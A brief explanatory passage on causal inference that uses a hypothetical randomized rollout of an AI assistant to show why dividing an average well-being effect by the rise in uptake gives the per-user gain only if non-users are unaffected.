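Random assignment alone doesn't show who was affected. Suppose access to an assistant raises the share of users in a district by 10 percentage points and average well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the average gain per new user, 0.1 standard deviations, only if access changed nothing for anybody else. The district average would have risen by the same amount if the new users had gained nothing and the other 90% of residents had each gained 0.011, perhaps because their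 friends asked them for advice less often.
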